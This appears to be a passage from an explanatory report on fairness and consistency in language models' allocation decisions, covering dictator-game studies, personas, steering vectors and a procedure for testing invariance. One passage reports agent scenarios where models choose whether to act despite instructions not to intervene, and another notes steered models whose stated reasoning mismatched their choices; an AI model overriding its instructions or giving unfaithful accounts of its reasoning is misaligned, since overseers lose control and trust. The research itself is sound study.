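| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 7.9% | 38.6% | 14.4% | 16.8% |
| Llama 3 70B | 6.5% | 25.8% | 13.6% | 36.2% |

People and the models differ most over equality. In a second problem with three people and four goods, 32.6% of people chose payoffs of (45, 45, 45). GPT-4o did so once in 100 runs, and the other models never did.

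This is not clearly a fault in the models. The same problem allows payoffs of (48, 60, 52), which are better for all three people than the most popular human answer. That is a good reason for a model to choose them, even though only 28.1% of people did. The reason does not apply to Llama, which usually proposed (48, 20, 97).

The models' neglect of equality is harder to defend when an equal division wastes nothing. In one problem, three people can each receive one good, for payoffs of 45, 40 and 45, and there are five units of money to hand out. Giving all the money to the second person brings everyone to 45. More than half of people (55.1%) found this division, compared with 8% of GPT-4o's answers, 2% of Gemini's and none of Claude's or Llama's.

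### Proposing a division or choosing one

Hosseini and Khanna then listed four or five divisions and asked the models which was fairest, instead of asking them to come up with one. The options came mostly from people's most common answers and showed only who would get what, so the models still had to work out the payoffs.

GPT-4o now chose the perfectly equal division in more than 60% of runs on each of five problems, and Claude did so in more than 70% on four of them. In the problem where equality made everyone worse off, both models chose it in over 80% of runs, although GPT-4o had proposed it only once in 100 and Claude never had. Gemini and Llama still almost never chose equality.

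When the researchers replaced the options in Nina, Paul and Rosa's problem with five unequal ones, the models split the same way. GPT-4o chose the option with the smallest gap between payoffs 89% of the time, and Claude 73%. Gemini chose the one with the largest gap 93% of the time, and Llama 73%.

One explanation is that an equal division is hard to find but easy to recognise. If so, the proposals partly reflect what GPT-4o and Claude could calculate, and the choices are better evidence of what they treat as fair. But a menu may also lead a model to compare payoffs and identify three that match. Either way, a caseworker who asks "How should I divide these?" and one who asks "Which of these is fairest?" can get answers based on different principles, even though nobody's claim has changed. Whoever writes the menu can also influence the result. When the researchers added the percentage of people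 who had chosen each option, every model's answers shifted significantly on at least one problem.

### Stated goals, personas and a stake in the outcome

The models often chose the division with the greatest total even when asked for a fair one. All four moved further towards the greatest total when Hosseini and Khanna asked instead for a division "acceptable by all", the "most desirable" one, or simply "an allocation". The phrase "an allocation" states no goal, so if an official forgets to mention fairness, the model may apply a rule that nobody chose.

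Telling the models that they cared about a principle had uneven results. With a persona that cared about total benefit, Claude produced the greatest total in 99% or 100% of runs on each of four problems. With a persona that cared about equality, GPT-4o produced perfect equality in about 17% of runs, and no other model exceeded 9% on any problem. Stating the principle as an explicit task usually made little difference. An exception was the problem with five units of money, where Claude found the best division for the worst-off person in 77% of runs when told to look for it, but in only 8% when told that it cared about that principle.

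People's answers did not change significantly when they were among the recipients, but the models' answers did, and not always in their own favour. In the problem with payoffs of (48, 60, 52), Claude usually proposed that division when it was an outsider. In a near-copy where Claude was the second person, it proposed (49, 40, 54) in 88% of runs, throwing away a good worth 20 to itself and at most 4 to anyone else. But when GPT-4o took Rosa's place among the three people with the bicycle and camera, it most often gave itself 52 instead of 43.

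The prompt for the near-copy also said that everyone had to agree to the proposal, so the two versions differed in more than the stake. Even so, needing agreement is a poor reason to discard something nobody else wants.

### Templates and lists

All of these changes altered the meaning of the request or the kind of answer required. Hosseini and Khanna also tested changing only the template or the order of the lists, and report the results in an appendix.

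The models normally answered freely, and a second prompt then asked them to restate their choice in JSON, a format that software can read easily. For the comparison, the first prompt included the JSON template. The most common division changed in three of the ten problems for GPT-4o, five for Llama, six for Gemini and seven for Claude. With the template, models more often gave each good to whoever valued it most.

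They also reordered the goods, the people or both in two of the problems. The next table shows the results for Nina, Paul and Rosa. Each figure is the share of runs in which the model chose the division it had chosen most often in the original order.

| Model | Original order | Goods reordered | People reordered | Both reordered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 77% | 58% | 4% | 76% |
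| Llama 3 70B | 62% | 11% | 47% | 49% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 36% | 43% | 19% | 15% |
| GPT-4o | 29% | 52% | 27% | 47% |

Reordering the people almost eliminated Claude's usual answer, but reordering both the people and the goods restored it. A simple preference for whoever comes first can't explain this pattern. A tester who tried only reordering both would have concluded that Claude ignored order.

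Repeating a prompt does not reveal whether the answer depends on the order of the goods. In a problem with six goods, Gemini gave the same division in 99 of 100 runs when the prompt included the JSON template. With the goods in a different order, it gave that division in only seven.

### Twenty models handing out work

Shi, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard*, tested a long series of allocations with newer models. Each of 20 models handed out maths problems and factual questions, one at a time, to 12 smaller language models. The researchers treated receiving a task as a benefit, like an offer of work. After each round, the allocating model was told whether the answer was right and how much it had cost, based on its length.

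The benchmark measures equality as one minus the Gini coefficient of the number of tasks each recipient got, and efficiency as correct answers relative to cost. An allocator's score is the product of the two, so it can't score well if it neglects either one. The researchers also scored some simple rules.

| Allocator | Equality | Return | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose whoever has had the fewest tasks | 0.959 | 38.90 | 36.46 |
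| Choose among those with the highest return | 0.250 | 122.19 | 31.24 |
| DeepSeek-V3, the highest-scoring model | 0.594 | 53.89 | 30.13 |
| Choose at random | 0.817 | 33.80 | 27.63 |
| GPT-5 High, the lowest-scoring model | 0.415 | 44.26 | 17.97 |

Shi and colleagues conclude that most models strongly favour total output over equality. The models did distribute work much less equally than random choice, but their returns were low. None had a return above 70, while the simple efficiency-based rule reached 122, and choosing at random scored better than 15 of the 20 models. Poor tracking of earlier rounds may explain part of this, because each model saw only the three most recent rounds of a series that could last about 100.

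Prompts that limited the length of the model's output made allocations less equal and more focused on return. Threats and temptations made them more equal but less efficient. A threat contains no information about any recipient, so it should not affect who gets the work, even if one likes the result. The abstract of the published version (Shi, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reports that common persuasion strategies easily change the allocations, but it no longer mentions length limits.

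The recipients were programs with nothing at stake, which limits what the benchmark can show about dividing things among people. It measures how models trade equality against output, and no recipient needs the work more than another.

### Evidence from moral verdicts

Three studies from 2026 test models' moral verdicts without having them divide anything. They are therefore indirect evidence about allocation, but they cover changes in wording that the allocation studies do not.

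In the largest study, *The Fragility of Moral Judgment in Large Language Models*, van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) collected 2,939 personal disputes from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. Four models (GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5 72B) judged whether the writer, the other party, both or neither was at fault. The researchers then changed either the story or the instructions and counted how often the verdict changed.

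| Change | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|
| None (the same request again) | 8.3% |
| A small edit, such as a different location or a missing sentence | 7.5% |
| An added persuasive sentence, such as "Everyone I talked to says I did the right thing" | 10.8% |
| The story retold from another point of view | 24.3% |
| The instructions moved to the system prompt | 22.5% |
| The explanation requested before the verdict | 22.8% |
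| No instructions or list of verdicts, only the story | 55.0% |

Small edits made no more difference than repeating the same request. Moving the instructions changed 39% of GPT-4.1's verdicts, even though the move added no facts and GPT-4.1 was the most consistent of the four models when the request stayed the same. The same move changed only 11% of Claude's verdicts.

Some of the other figures probably overstate the models' errors. Readers have more reason to doubt a story told by one of the people involved than the same story told by an apparent outsider, so changing the point of view can change the evidence. The 55% includes many answers in which the model offered advice without blaming anyone. The researchers also had to use another model to sort these free answers into categories, and two people doing the same job agreed only 66% of the time.

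In *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026) put short emotional passages before moral questions. Some were pleasant, such as a description of a picnic, and others unpleasant, such as a description of a foul smell. When one action was clearly better, unpleasant passages lowered the probability that Llama 3.2 3B would choose it by more than 30 percentage points on average.

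That figure compares an unpleasant passage with no passage. Compared with a neutral passage, the largest drop for any model was a little over 10 points, so extra text in the prompt, pleasant or not, caused much of Llama's drop. Three of the four models were very small. The fourth, GPT-4.1, showed no significant change when it judged other people's conduct. Telling models to ignore irrelevant context did not reliably help, and it increased the effect for two of the small models.

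In *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026) tested nine frontier models as agents that had to act or wait. In one scenario, the agent detects a chemical leak but has instructions not to intervene before a legal review. The researchers wrote five paraphrases of each scenario at five levels of severity and ran each version 100 times.

Besides invariance to paraphrase, they require that the rate of action move in only one direction or stay the same as the harm grows. When they compare paraphrases, they subtract the variance expected from random sampling, which is *p*(1 − *p*)/*n* for a rate *p* over *n* runs. For a rate of 50% over 100 runs, that variance corresponds to a standard deviation of five percentage points.

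The largest difference between paraphrases was 99 points, which chance can't explain even given the many comparisons made. No model met the researchers' standard for a coherent policy across all three scenarios, and doing well in one scenario did not predict doing well in another.

### Why such details change the answers

One likely cause is that the models often hand out goods one at a time to people who value them highly, a pattern Hosseini and Khanna found in the models' explanations. Computer scientists call this a greedy procedure because it takes the best available step without considering the overall allocation.

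The order in which people choose can change their payoffs. Suppose Nina, Paul and Rosa take turns choosing the good they value most, and the remaining good goes to whoever is worst off. If they choose in that order, Nina takes the camera, Paul the guitar and Rosa the bicycle. Rosa also gets the vase, so the payoffs are 47 for Nina, 48 for Paul and 43 for Rosa. If Rosa goes first, she takes the guitar, Nina the camera and Paul the bicycle. Rosa again gets the vase, but the payoffs are now 47 for Nina, 45 for Paul and 52 for Rosa, who gains nine points by choosing first.

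A model can also make mistakes when following the procedure. In one answer, GPT-4o gave Nina the camera, Paul the guitar and Rosa the vase, then said that the bicycle should go to the person with the lowest total. That was Rosa, with 20, but GPT-4o gave it to Nina, who already had 47. Giving it to Rosa would have produced the envy-free division.

The JSON template may encourage the same approach. It lists each good with a blank for the recipient's name, and Hosseini and Khanna suggest that a model can treat this as a request to find the best recipient for each good. Choosing recipients one good at a time in this way tends to produce the greatest total. Cookson and colleagues found a similar effect when they listed everyone's values for a good on the same line.

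Some formats also make a model answer before it has reasoned. A model writes its response from beginning to end, so an explanation that comes after the verdict can't influence the verdict. Shi and colleagues' length limits are one example, and in most of Shaw and colleagues' trials on choosing an action, the model could write only "A" or "B". When Shaw and colleagues let models reason first, the emotional passages had less effect, but still some.

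More reasoning only partly solves the problem. Four reasoning models in van Nuenen and Sachdeva's study still changed 19.4% of their verdicts when the instructions changed. QwQ-32B, which rechecked its conclusions most often, was the least stable. Models tended to recheck their conclusions on the same disputes, which suggests that rechecking was more an indication that a case was hard than a way of resolving it.

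Models change their verdicts more easily in close cases. When a model had originally found nobody at fault, changes to the story altered its verdict 54% of the time, compared with 8.9% when it had blamed the other party. Verdicts were also more likely to change in disputes where the model gave different answers when asked twice. The kidney patients fit this pattern, since swapping them mattered only for the feature on which the models were least settled.

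But a close case should produce mixed answers under every wording, so closeness can't easily explain why Gemini gave one division 99 times out of 100 in one order and seven times in another. The order itself seems to have determined the answer there.

Models can also favour an option because of its position or label, such as "A". Shaw and colleagues guarded against this by asking each question with the two actions in both orders and averaging the results. Averaging removes the position effect from a study's results, but someone who asks the question once still gets an answer that depends on the order.

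### How much a changed answer matters

A flip rate counts every changed answer equally, but some changes do much more harm than others. If the purpose is to help the worst-off, the harm of a switch is how far it lowers the smallest payoff among Nina, Paul and Rosa. Switching between (45, 45, 45) and (47, 45, 52) leaves that payoff at 45. Switching from either of them to (47, 48, 43) lowers it by two points, while switching to (47, 93, 20) lowers it by 25, and Rosa bears the whole loss.

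A tester can measure this as

loss = *W*(best division) − average *W* over all runs,

where *W* scores a division by the stated purpose, here its lowest payoff. A model that alternates between (45, 45, 45) and (47, 45, 52) has a loss of zero despite changing its answer constantly. A model that always chooses (47, 93, 20) has a loss of 25 and a flip rate of zero. If the purpose were the greatest total, (47, 93, 20) would be the best of the four, so the loss from a flip can't be calculated without a purpose.

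Gemini went from choosing the division with payoffs of (52, 48, 51) in 99 runs to choosing it in seven, which is a serious change under almost any purpose. That division was envy-free, best for the worst-off person and highest in total. Only strict equality favours a different division, which gives each person 45 and leaves all three worse off.

When the order of names decides a model's choice between two equally good divisions, the choice can still be unfair to the people involved. Two patients may have equal claims to a kidney, so that both outcomes are equally good, but each has a great deal to lose. If the model breaks ties in favour of the first name and the hospital lists patients alphabetically, the patient whose name comes later in the alphabet will lose every time. Shuffling the names before each request would give both patients the same chance. Shuffling would be a poor remedy when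 one division is worse than the other, because it would leave the choice between them to luck.

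## Personas and steering

A system prompt often starts by telling a model who it is. "You administer a hardship fund for tenants" gives the model a role with a mandate. It specifies what the money is for and whom it is meant to help, so under the four-part test it can change the allocation. "You are a generous person" gives the model a personality, and it should not affect the division in the same way because it adds nothing about the tenants, the money or the purpose.

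When the sum is fixed, it is hard to say what generosity would require. If a charity has $900 for its tenants Leila, Tom and Grace, any extra money for one of them has to come from the others' shares. A persona can reasonably change how warmly the model writes to the tenants, but not how much each of them gets.

An instruction to be "generous" means more when the deployer can choose to spend more. A hotel chain might let an AI compensate guests for faults in their rooms and tell it to be generous. The money is the chain's own, so paying $80 instead of $50 for every broken shower is a fair reading of the instruction. Novelists and researchers who simulate human behaviour also have good reasons to set a personality. But a personality should never change who counts as needy, because a tenant's debt doesn't depend on the character of whoever reads about it. A charity that wants to pay more, or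 to accept weaker proof, should say which, since "generous" could mean either.

### Product prompts that shift the split

*Benevolent Dictators?* (Einwiller, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2025) tested how system prompts affect how models play the dictator game. Eight models each divided $10 between themselves and another participant. The researchers worded the request in ten neutral ways and repeated each ten times. They compared an empty system prompt and three short ones, such as "You are a helpful assistant", with the long system prompts of four products (DeepSeek, Claude, Grok and Gemini).

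The usual result was an equal split, whereas people give away about 28% on average. The short prompts made little difference, except to Mixtral. DeepSeek's product prompt made the DeepSeek, Gemini and GPT models noticeably more generous, and Grok's prompt did the same for Gemini and GPT. Claude's prompt had no significant effect. The paper lists Llama both among the models that shifted and among those that did not. Einwiller and colleagues chart these shifts but don't state their size. They also had each model extract the amounts from its own answers, which could introduce errors.

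Developers presumably did not write these general-purpose product prompts to control generosity, so a company could change how its AI shares money by editing a prompt for another reason. Gemini also gave away far more when the unit was "BTC" than when it was "Bitcoin", although they are the same currency.

### The Fehr-Schmidt function

To compare models with people, economists often use a formula that Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt published in 1999. It assumes that people like money but dislike inequality, whether they are behind or ahead. For two people,

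*U* = own − *α* × max(other − own, 0) − *β* × max(own − other, 0).

"Own" and "other" are the two payoffs. *α* measures how much a person dislikes having less than the other person, and *β* measures how much they dislike having more. The table applies the formula to a dictator with $10 and an *α* of 0.5.

| Dictator keeps | Other gets | *U* if *β* = 0.3 | *U* if *β* = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | $0 | 7.0 | 3.0 |
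| $8 | $2 | 6.2 | 3.8 |
| $5 | $5 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| $4 | $6 | 3.0 | 3.0 |

The dictator does best by keeping everything when *β* is 0.3 and by splitting equally when it is 0.7. The switch comes at 0.5, because each dollar given away costs the dictator $1 and narrows the gap by $2. The formula never makes an $8/$2 split the single best choice, so researchers who fit it to real data add some randomness to the choices.

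Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) estimated these numbers for nine models that anyone can download in *What Do LLMs Want?*, a US Federal Reserve working paper. *β* was between about 1.5 and 3.7 for eight of them, and 0.17 for Llama 4 Maverick. They cite human averages of about 0.42 and 0.49 for the two kinds of aversion, and conclude that most models dislike inequality more than people do.

The direction of this result is more reliable than its size. Taken literally, a *β* above 1 means that the dictator would rather throw away a dollar than be a dollar further ahead, a choice the game never offered. The game also can't separate *α* and *β* from the amount of randomness, *λ*. When payoffs are shares of the pot, the offers determine only (2*β* − 1)/*λ* and (1 + 2*α*)/*λ*, so *α* = 0.5, *β* = 1 and *λ* = 0.1 predict exactly the same offers as *α* = 1.5, *β* = 1.5 and *λ* = 0.2. If a model's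 offers cluster at half, we can conclude that its *β* is above 0.5, but not how far above.

### Player, adviser and currency trader

Cook and colleagues described the game in three ways. In one, the model advised Player A, and the prompt included a reminder that A wanted as many points as possible. In another, the model was Player A. In the third, the model divided the pot with the user. The table shows the estimated share of the pot that went to the other side.

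| Model | Advises Player A | Is Player A | Divides with the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 1% | 44% | 16% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 6% | 51% | 29% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 1% | 45% | 46% |
| OLMo 2 | 53% | 54% | 51% |
| Phi 4 | 52% | 45% | 54% |
| Gemma 3 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The low offers in the first column are correct because the adviser has a mandate. OLMo 2 and Phi 4 look more consistent, but they advised a client who wanted to keep as much money as possible to give away half. The difference between the other two columns is harder to justify, since neither prompt gives the model a mandate and the payoffs are the same. Mistral Small 3.1 gave a user about a third of what it gave Player B.

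Some of the apparent generosity may come from confusing this game with the ultimatum game. Phi 4's justification for one offer was that people commonly accept 40–50%. Acceptance matters in the ultimatum game, but in this game Player A keeps the whole pot if B refuses.

The researchers then hid the social context but kept the payoffs the same. In one version, a currency trader can offer a buyer a discount, but gets the full market price if the buyer refuses. Both Llama 4 models now offered no discount. Offers generally fell as the descriptions became more technical or anonymous. In a version about selling leftover yen, five models made about the same offers whether the buyer was an acquaintance or the seller's best friend.

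Cook and colleagues take the drop as a sign that the models' fairness is fragile. But the disguise changed the situation as well as the wording. Two people dividing a pot both have some claim to it, while an institution buying currency has no claim to a discount. A person can consistently share a windfall equally and charge the market price at work. The disguise also seems to have stopped the models from recognising a famous experiment, so it is unclear how much of the drop came from each cause.

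### Life stories and single words

Cook and colleagues also gave the models 60 detailed personas, such as a 54-year-old secretary with Southern charm. The choice of persona explained about two thirds of the variation in Gemma 3's offers, but less than 6% for each other model. As an accountant, Mistral Small 3.1 still offered 45% and justified the offer in an accountant's language.

Ma (2024), in *Can Machines Think Like Humans?*, had also found no consistent pattern in older models given random ages, incomes, jobs and personality types. The Llama and Gemma models gave more when assigned a higher household income, while the Phi and Qwen models gave less. Even within the Llama family, a female persona raised giving in the largest model but had no significant effect in the mid-sized one.

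Naming the trait directly can work much better. In *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) changed one word in a prompt for Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024. The model gave away 46.4% of its money with no persona, 49.1% as a "generous decision maker" and 22.1% as a "selfish" one. "Generous" had little effect, probably because the model already gave nearly half without a persona.

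### The features behind the word

Zhang and colleagues then looked for the parts of the model that represent the difference between "generous" and "selfish". They used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's internal activity into many features, often with recognisable meanings. They kept the 2,048 features (0.024% of the total) that differed in the same direction across nine pairs of prompts. Most were in the middle layers.

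The researchers sorted some of these features by the tasks that activated them. One group of 328 was more active in multi-step reasoning, and another of 327 in quick associations and judgements of sentiment. To test whether the features affect giving, the researchers kept the generous prompt but replaced the features' values with those from the selfish prompt. Replacing the reasoning group's values cut giving by 10.3 percentage points, compared with 1.0 for the other group and 0.6 for a random set of the remaining features. The reasoning group alone therefore accounts for more than a third of the 27-point gap between the two prompts.

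Researchers can also push a model towards a trait without changing the prompt. They record the difference in internal activity between two contrasting prompts and add a multiple of it while the model answers:

new activity = old activity + *s* × (activity for "generous" − activity for "selfish").

The added direction is called a control vector, or steering vector, and *s* sets its strength. Zhang and colleagues built theirs from the two groups of features, and it also worked in other games. In the trust game, a player can invest money with a partner who may return some of the gains. Llama invested 16.4% of its money without steering, 43.2% when steered towards generosity and 2.8% when steered towards selfishness. The same steering barely changed its answers to three number puzzles, so the vector was not simply raising every number.

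Cook and colleagues made a steering vector from the contrast between "fair and equitable" and "rationally optimizing" agents, using only the currency-trading version of the dictator game. The vector also changed offers in the ordinary version. At extreme steering strengths, even Gemma 3, which otherwise gave nothing, moved towards an equal split.

Steering can fail when it is too strong. In *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026), an altruism vector raised average giving from $15 to as much as $55, which was more than half of what the model had. Steering strongly in the opposite direction also increased giving. At high strengths, the model's stated reasoning sometimes did not match its choice, and it occasionally switched between English and Chinese.

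None of these games includes a recipient who needs the money more than another. They show that a model can become more or less willing to give away its own money, but not whether it would still rank Leila, Tom and Grace by their debts.

### When the model judges its own share

Han and colleagues tested generous and selfish personas on the pirates' treasure, where the model judges a share it has already received. They compared the models with 150 people who saw the same questions.

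The models were stricter than people about which shares they accepted. If four pirates divide a treasure that one of them values at $240, a proportional share for that pirate is worth at least $60. People often accepted shares that met only a weaker standard than this, and most models did so much less often. When the models could not see how the others had divided the rest, the only shares that most of them consistently accepted were worth at least half of the total, or $120 in this example. When they could see everyone's items, they strongly preferred divisions in which no pirate would rather have another's share.

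Almost every model also refused swaps that would help another pirate at its own expense, while a substantial fraction of people agreed to them. When a swap would leave neither pirate worse off, models took it more than 80% of the time and people less than half the time. Newer and larger models' answers were not reliably closer to people's. GPT-5.6 Terra matched individual human answers 61% of the time, compared with 67% for the much smaller Phi-4.

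Han and colleagues added a sentence describing the model as "a generous person who cares about the well-being of others", or as a selfish one, and found no consistent shift in which shares it accepted. A generous persona should presumably make a model accept smaller shares, and it did tend to raise acceptance of some modest ones. But it also made Gemini 2.5 Pro less likely to accept some better shares, including some worth at least half the treasure. The selfish persona, which should presumably make a model demand more, sometimes raised acceptance too. Changing the pirates to siblings or refugees, or the treasure to disaster relief, also had little overall effect.

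The question itself mattered much more. The next table shows how often people and models treated their share as fair, either by calling it acceptable or by declining to swap it.

| | Asked if the share is acceptable | Offered a swap |
|---|---|---|
| People | 73% | 31% |
| Phi-4 | 63% | 26% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 43% | 27% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 30% | 26% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 25% | 46% |

The written reasoning of three models helps explain this. When shown only their own items, the models mostly checked whether they had at least a quarter of the total value. When offered a swap, they mostly considered their own gain, unless the division was already envy-free. A company that uses a model to negotiate for a customer therefore chooses a standard of fairness, perhaps unknowingly, when it chooses the question. A strict standard can be risky, because the model may turn down a deal that the customer would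 have accepted.

Training on the human answers did not solve the problem. Phi-4 mostly learned to repeat the most common answer, and Gemma 3's accuracy on the swap questions fell by more than 40%. Han and colleagues blame the small amount of human data.

### Sadness and giving

A deployer can also give a model a mood, perhaps to make it sound sympathetic. In experiments on people, sadness tends to increase giving. In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) tested whether it does the same in several small and mid-sized models. They induced sadness with either a prompt or a steering vector, then had the models divide sums of $5 to $15 in the dictator game.

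Sadness prompts and sadness steering vectors both increased giving in models that reasoned before answering. Results for the other models were weaker and mixed. A prompted model seems to reason calmly about how a sad person would behave and then follow that conclusion, whereas a vector seems to give the reasoning itself an emotional tone. The strength of the effect was hard to adjust with prompts. In a related test, even a prompt for "mild" fear could stop a model from taking almost any gamble.

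The test most relevant to a hardship fund involved public assistance rather than the model's own money. The models read short cases, such as a patient leaving hospital who needs $225 for oxygen equipment, and said whether assistance should rise or fall. Sadness increased the recommended help in many models. Anger often increased it too, although anger makes people less willing to help. Both effects are faults, because the patient's need doesn't depend on the model's mood.

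*On Emotion-Sensitive Decision Making of Small Language Model Agents* (2026) found that the effects of emotion vary with the model and the game, and are sometimes the opposite of those in people. A deployer who wants a sympathetic tone would do better to ask for it in the wording of the reply, then check that the amounts allocated have not changed.

### What a dictator-game score measures

If one word can cut Llama's giving from 46% to 22%, each figure describes the model with a particular prompt, not a fixed preference. This limits what a company can learn from a published score, since its product will use a different prompt and often a different question.

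Changes that nobody asked for, such as those caused by adding a product prompt or replacing "Bitcoin" with "BTC", are better evidence for this than the persona results. A person asked to play a miser would also keep the money, and we wouldn't conclude that they had no views of their own about sharing.

Models can also be consistent in some respects. In Cook and colleagues' study, the size of the pot made almost no difference to the offers. A score can therefore usefully describe a model's default behaviour if researchers try many neutral prompts and report the spread.

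### Whether flexibility is a virtue

Deployers may want a model's distributive choices to change with its persona. A novelist needs the model to play a convincing miser, and a hotel may want its complaints desk to be more forgiving than its rivals'. A model that gave the same answer in every character would not meet either need.

This is a good reason to make personas possible, but deployers often can't use the kind of flexibility found in these studies. "Selfish" had a large effect on Llama, but "generous" had almost none. The same two traits moved the pirates' judgements in no consistent direction, and detailed life stories hardly changed most models' offers. Prompts written for other purposes made some models more generous. The hotel can't rely on a setting that may do nothing and may change when somebody edits another part of the prompt.

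A persona can also change an AI's choices more than intended. The hotel's persona is meant to make the AI pay every guest with a broken shower more, say $80 instead of $50. If the AI also starts to accept weaker evidence, or pays more to guests with sad stories, it has changed who qualifies, which the hotel did not ask for.

For a hardship fund, a written rule is a better tool than a personality because it makes the model's mistakes easier to find. If the charity asks for equal shares capped at need, a caseworker can see that Grace should get $400 and correct the model if it gives her a different amount. Asking only for generosity leaves the caseworker with no figure to check against. The model may still not follow the rule, since Hosseini and Khanna found that stating a goal often changed the models' divisions very little.

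## Testing for the right invariances

A charity that wants to know how a model will divide its hardship fund has to test the model on requests like its own. The tests have to check both that the model's choices stay the same when irrelevant features change and that they respond to relevant ones.

A model that always splits the money equally passes every invariance test and fails every sensitivity test, because nothing in the request affects its answer. A model that gives the most to whoever has the longest description passes many sensitivity tests, since adding a hardship usually adds words. But it fails invariance tests, because it also gives a tenant more when the tester adds an irrelevant detail, such as the colour of her front door.

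### The procedure

1. State the purpose of the allocation and list the features that vary between real requests.
2. Classify each feature as relevant, irrelevant or contested, and write down the reason.
3. Write minimal pairs for each feature, using many different cases.
4. Have people check that each pair differs only in the way it should.
5. Send identical prompts repeatedly to measure how much the answers vary by chance.
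6. Send the changed prompts and compare the resulting changes with chance.
7. Report the results for each feature separately.

The next table shows a few pairs for a charity with $900 for tenants who are behind on their rent.

| Feature | Class and reason | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order | Irrelevant, because it alters nobody's claim | Leila, Tom, Grace | Grace, Leila, Tom |
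| Spelling | Irrelevant, because the facts are the same | "I haven't paid since March" | "i havent payed since march" |
| Size of debt | Relevant, because the fund exists to clear rent debts | Leila owes $200 | Leila owes $300 |
| Cause of debt | Contested, because people disagree about blame | Grace gambled, Tom was in hospital | Tom gambled, Grace was in hospital |

Classifying the features takes moral judgement. The tester should do it before seeing any answers, so that they aren't tempted to reclassify a feature after an awkward result. Shaw and colleagues, who added emotional passages to moral questions, concede that moral irrelevance is subjective and depends on context. They left out passages about events such as a death in the family, which might excuse someone from their usual duties. If informed people disagree about whether a feature should count, the tester can classify it as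 contested.

A small edit can change more than the tester intended. Raising Leila's debt from $200 to $300 may suggest that she has missed more payments and is a less reliable tenant. Stating the number of missed payments in both versions prevents this. Testers can find such problems by asking reviewers what they would conclude about Leila from one version but not the other, before telling them which feature is under test.

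Two reviewers read 100 of the disputes that van Nuenen and Sachdeva had edited with a model. Both thought every edit preserved the central conflict, but about 6% failed at least one of five checks, for example because the tone had shifted. *Brittlebench* (2026), a test of how much wording affects models, uses a language model to check samples of every type of edit. Three experts also check samples of the types most likely to change the meaning, such as typos and deleted words.

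### Measuring chance variation

The baseline has to use the same comparison as the test. In van Nuenen and Sachdeva's study, small edits changed 7.5% of verdicts, slightly less than the 8.3% they report for repeating the same request. But the 8.3% is the share of disputes in which any of three identical runs disagreed, while the 7.5% is how often one new verdict differed from the most common of the three. Suppose a model chooses between two verdicts and gives the less common one 10% of the time. Three runs will disagree 27% of the time, but a new run will differ from the majority only about 12% of the time. So the small edits may have had some effect.

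Repeating the prompt also doesn't show whether an effect is specific to the feature under test. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer to 14.9% of them, compared with 14.1% when they paraphrased one sentence instead. In another experiment, they tested two Llama models with changes of gender and style. In 14 of 24 combinations of change, question and model, the change had a larger effect than repeating the prompt. But in 12 of those 14, the effect was not clearly larger than that of a paraphrase that altered a similar share of the text.

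From a patient's point of view, an answer that changes with gender is a fault even if a paraphrase would have changed it too. But a developer who wants to fix the problem needs to know whether the model reacts to gender in particular or to any edit, because removing gendered words won't help if it reacts to any edit. Yang and colleagues also point out that some paraphrases may alter the meaning, which would make real effects of gender harder to detect.

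On one medical question, the share of changed answers rose from 6% to 14% as the share of text altered by the paraphrase rose from 5% to 60%. A one-word change of gender could therefore look harmless when compared with a paraphrase that rewrites half the case.

Counting changed answers can also miss a small bias that always goes the same way. Yang and colleagues had models decide whether short biographies described professors or nurses. Making the person in a biography female shifted Qwen3-32B consistently toward "nurse", but the share of answers that changed was only 0.7 percentage points higher than with a paraphrase. In an allocation, a test that counts only changes above $50 would miss a $40 loss for whoever comes last on the list, even if it happened every time. The tester should therefore also report the average change in dollars.

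*Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models* (2025) describes a method for comparing the whole spread of answers before and after a change. The method gives the size of the shift and a p-value, which is the probability of a shift at least that large if the change had no effect.

### An example with 200 cases

Suppose a charity tests a model on 200 invented cases, each with a fixed sum to divide among several tenants. For each case, the charity sends the original prompt twice, then a version with the tenants in a different order, then a version in which one tenant owes more. It treats changes of $50 or less as no change.

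| Test | Result | Cases | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same prompt again | Allocation moves | 8 | 4% |
| Tenants reordered | Allocation moves | 22 | 11% |
| One tenant's need raised | That tenant gets more | 170 | 85% |
| One tenant's need raised | No change | 24 | 12% |
| One tenant's need raised | That tenant gets less | 6 | 3% |

Reordering the tenants changes the allocation in 11% of cases, but 4% would probably have changed anyway, so the best estimate of the effect of order is 7 percentage points.

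With only 200 cases, all of these rates are uncertain. An approximate 95% confidence interval for the share of cases in which the needier tenant gets more is

0.85 ± 1.96 × √(0.85 × 0.15 ÷ 200),

or about 80% to 90%. If the charity repeated the whole test many times with new cases, about 95% of the intervals calculated this way would contain the model's true rate.

The interval for the excess depends on how many cases moved in both comparisons. If five did, three moved only when the tester repeated the prompt and 17 only when the tester reordered the tenants. The interval is then about 2.7 to 11.3 percentage points, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole effect.

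Chance could explain many of the six cases in which the needier tenant got less, even though they look like the worst errors, since eight allocations moved when nothing had changed. To check, the tester can run both versions of each of the six cases 20 times and compare the average shares. Some of the 24 cases with no change may not be errors either, because equal shares capped at need don't always give a needier tenant more.

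A single combined score would hide most of this. Suppose the charity tests ten irrelevant features and one relevant feature on 200 cases each, and the model does as well on the other nine irrelevant features as on order. The model passes 1,950 of the 2,200 tests, or 88.6%. A model that always splits the money equally passes 2,000, or 90.9%, so it ranks higher even though it never responds to need.

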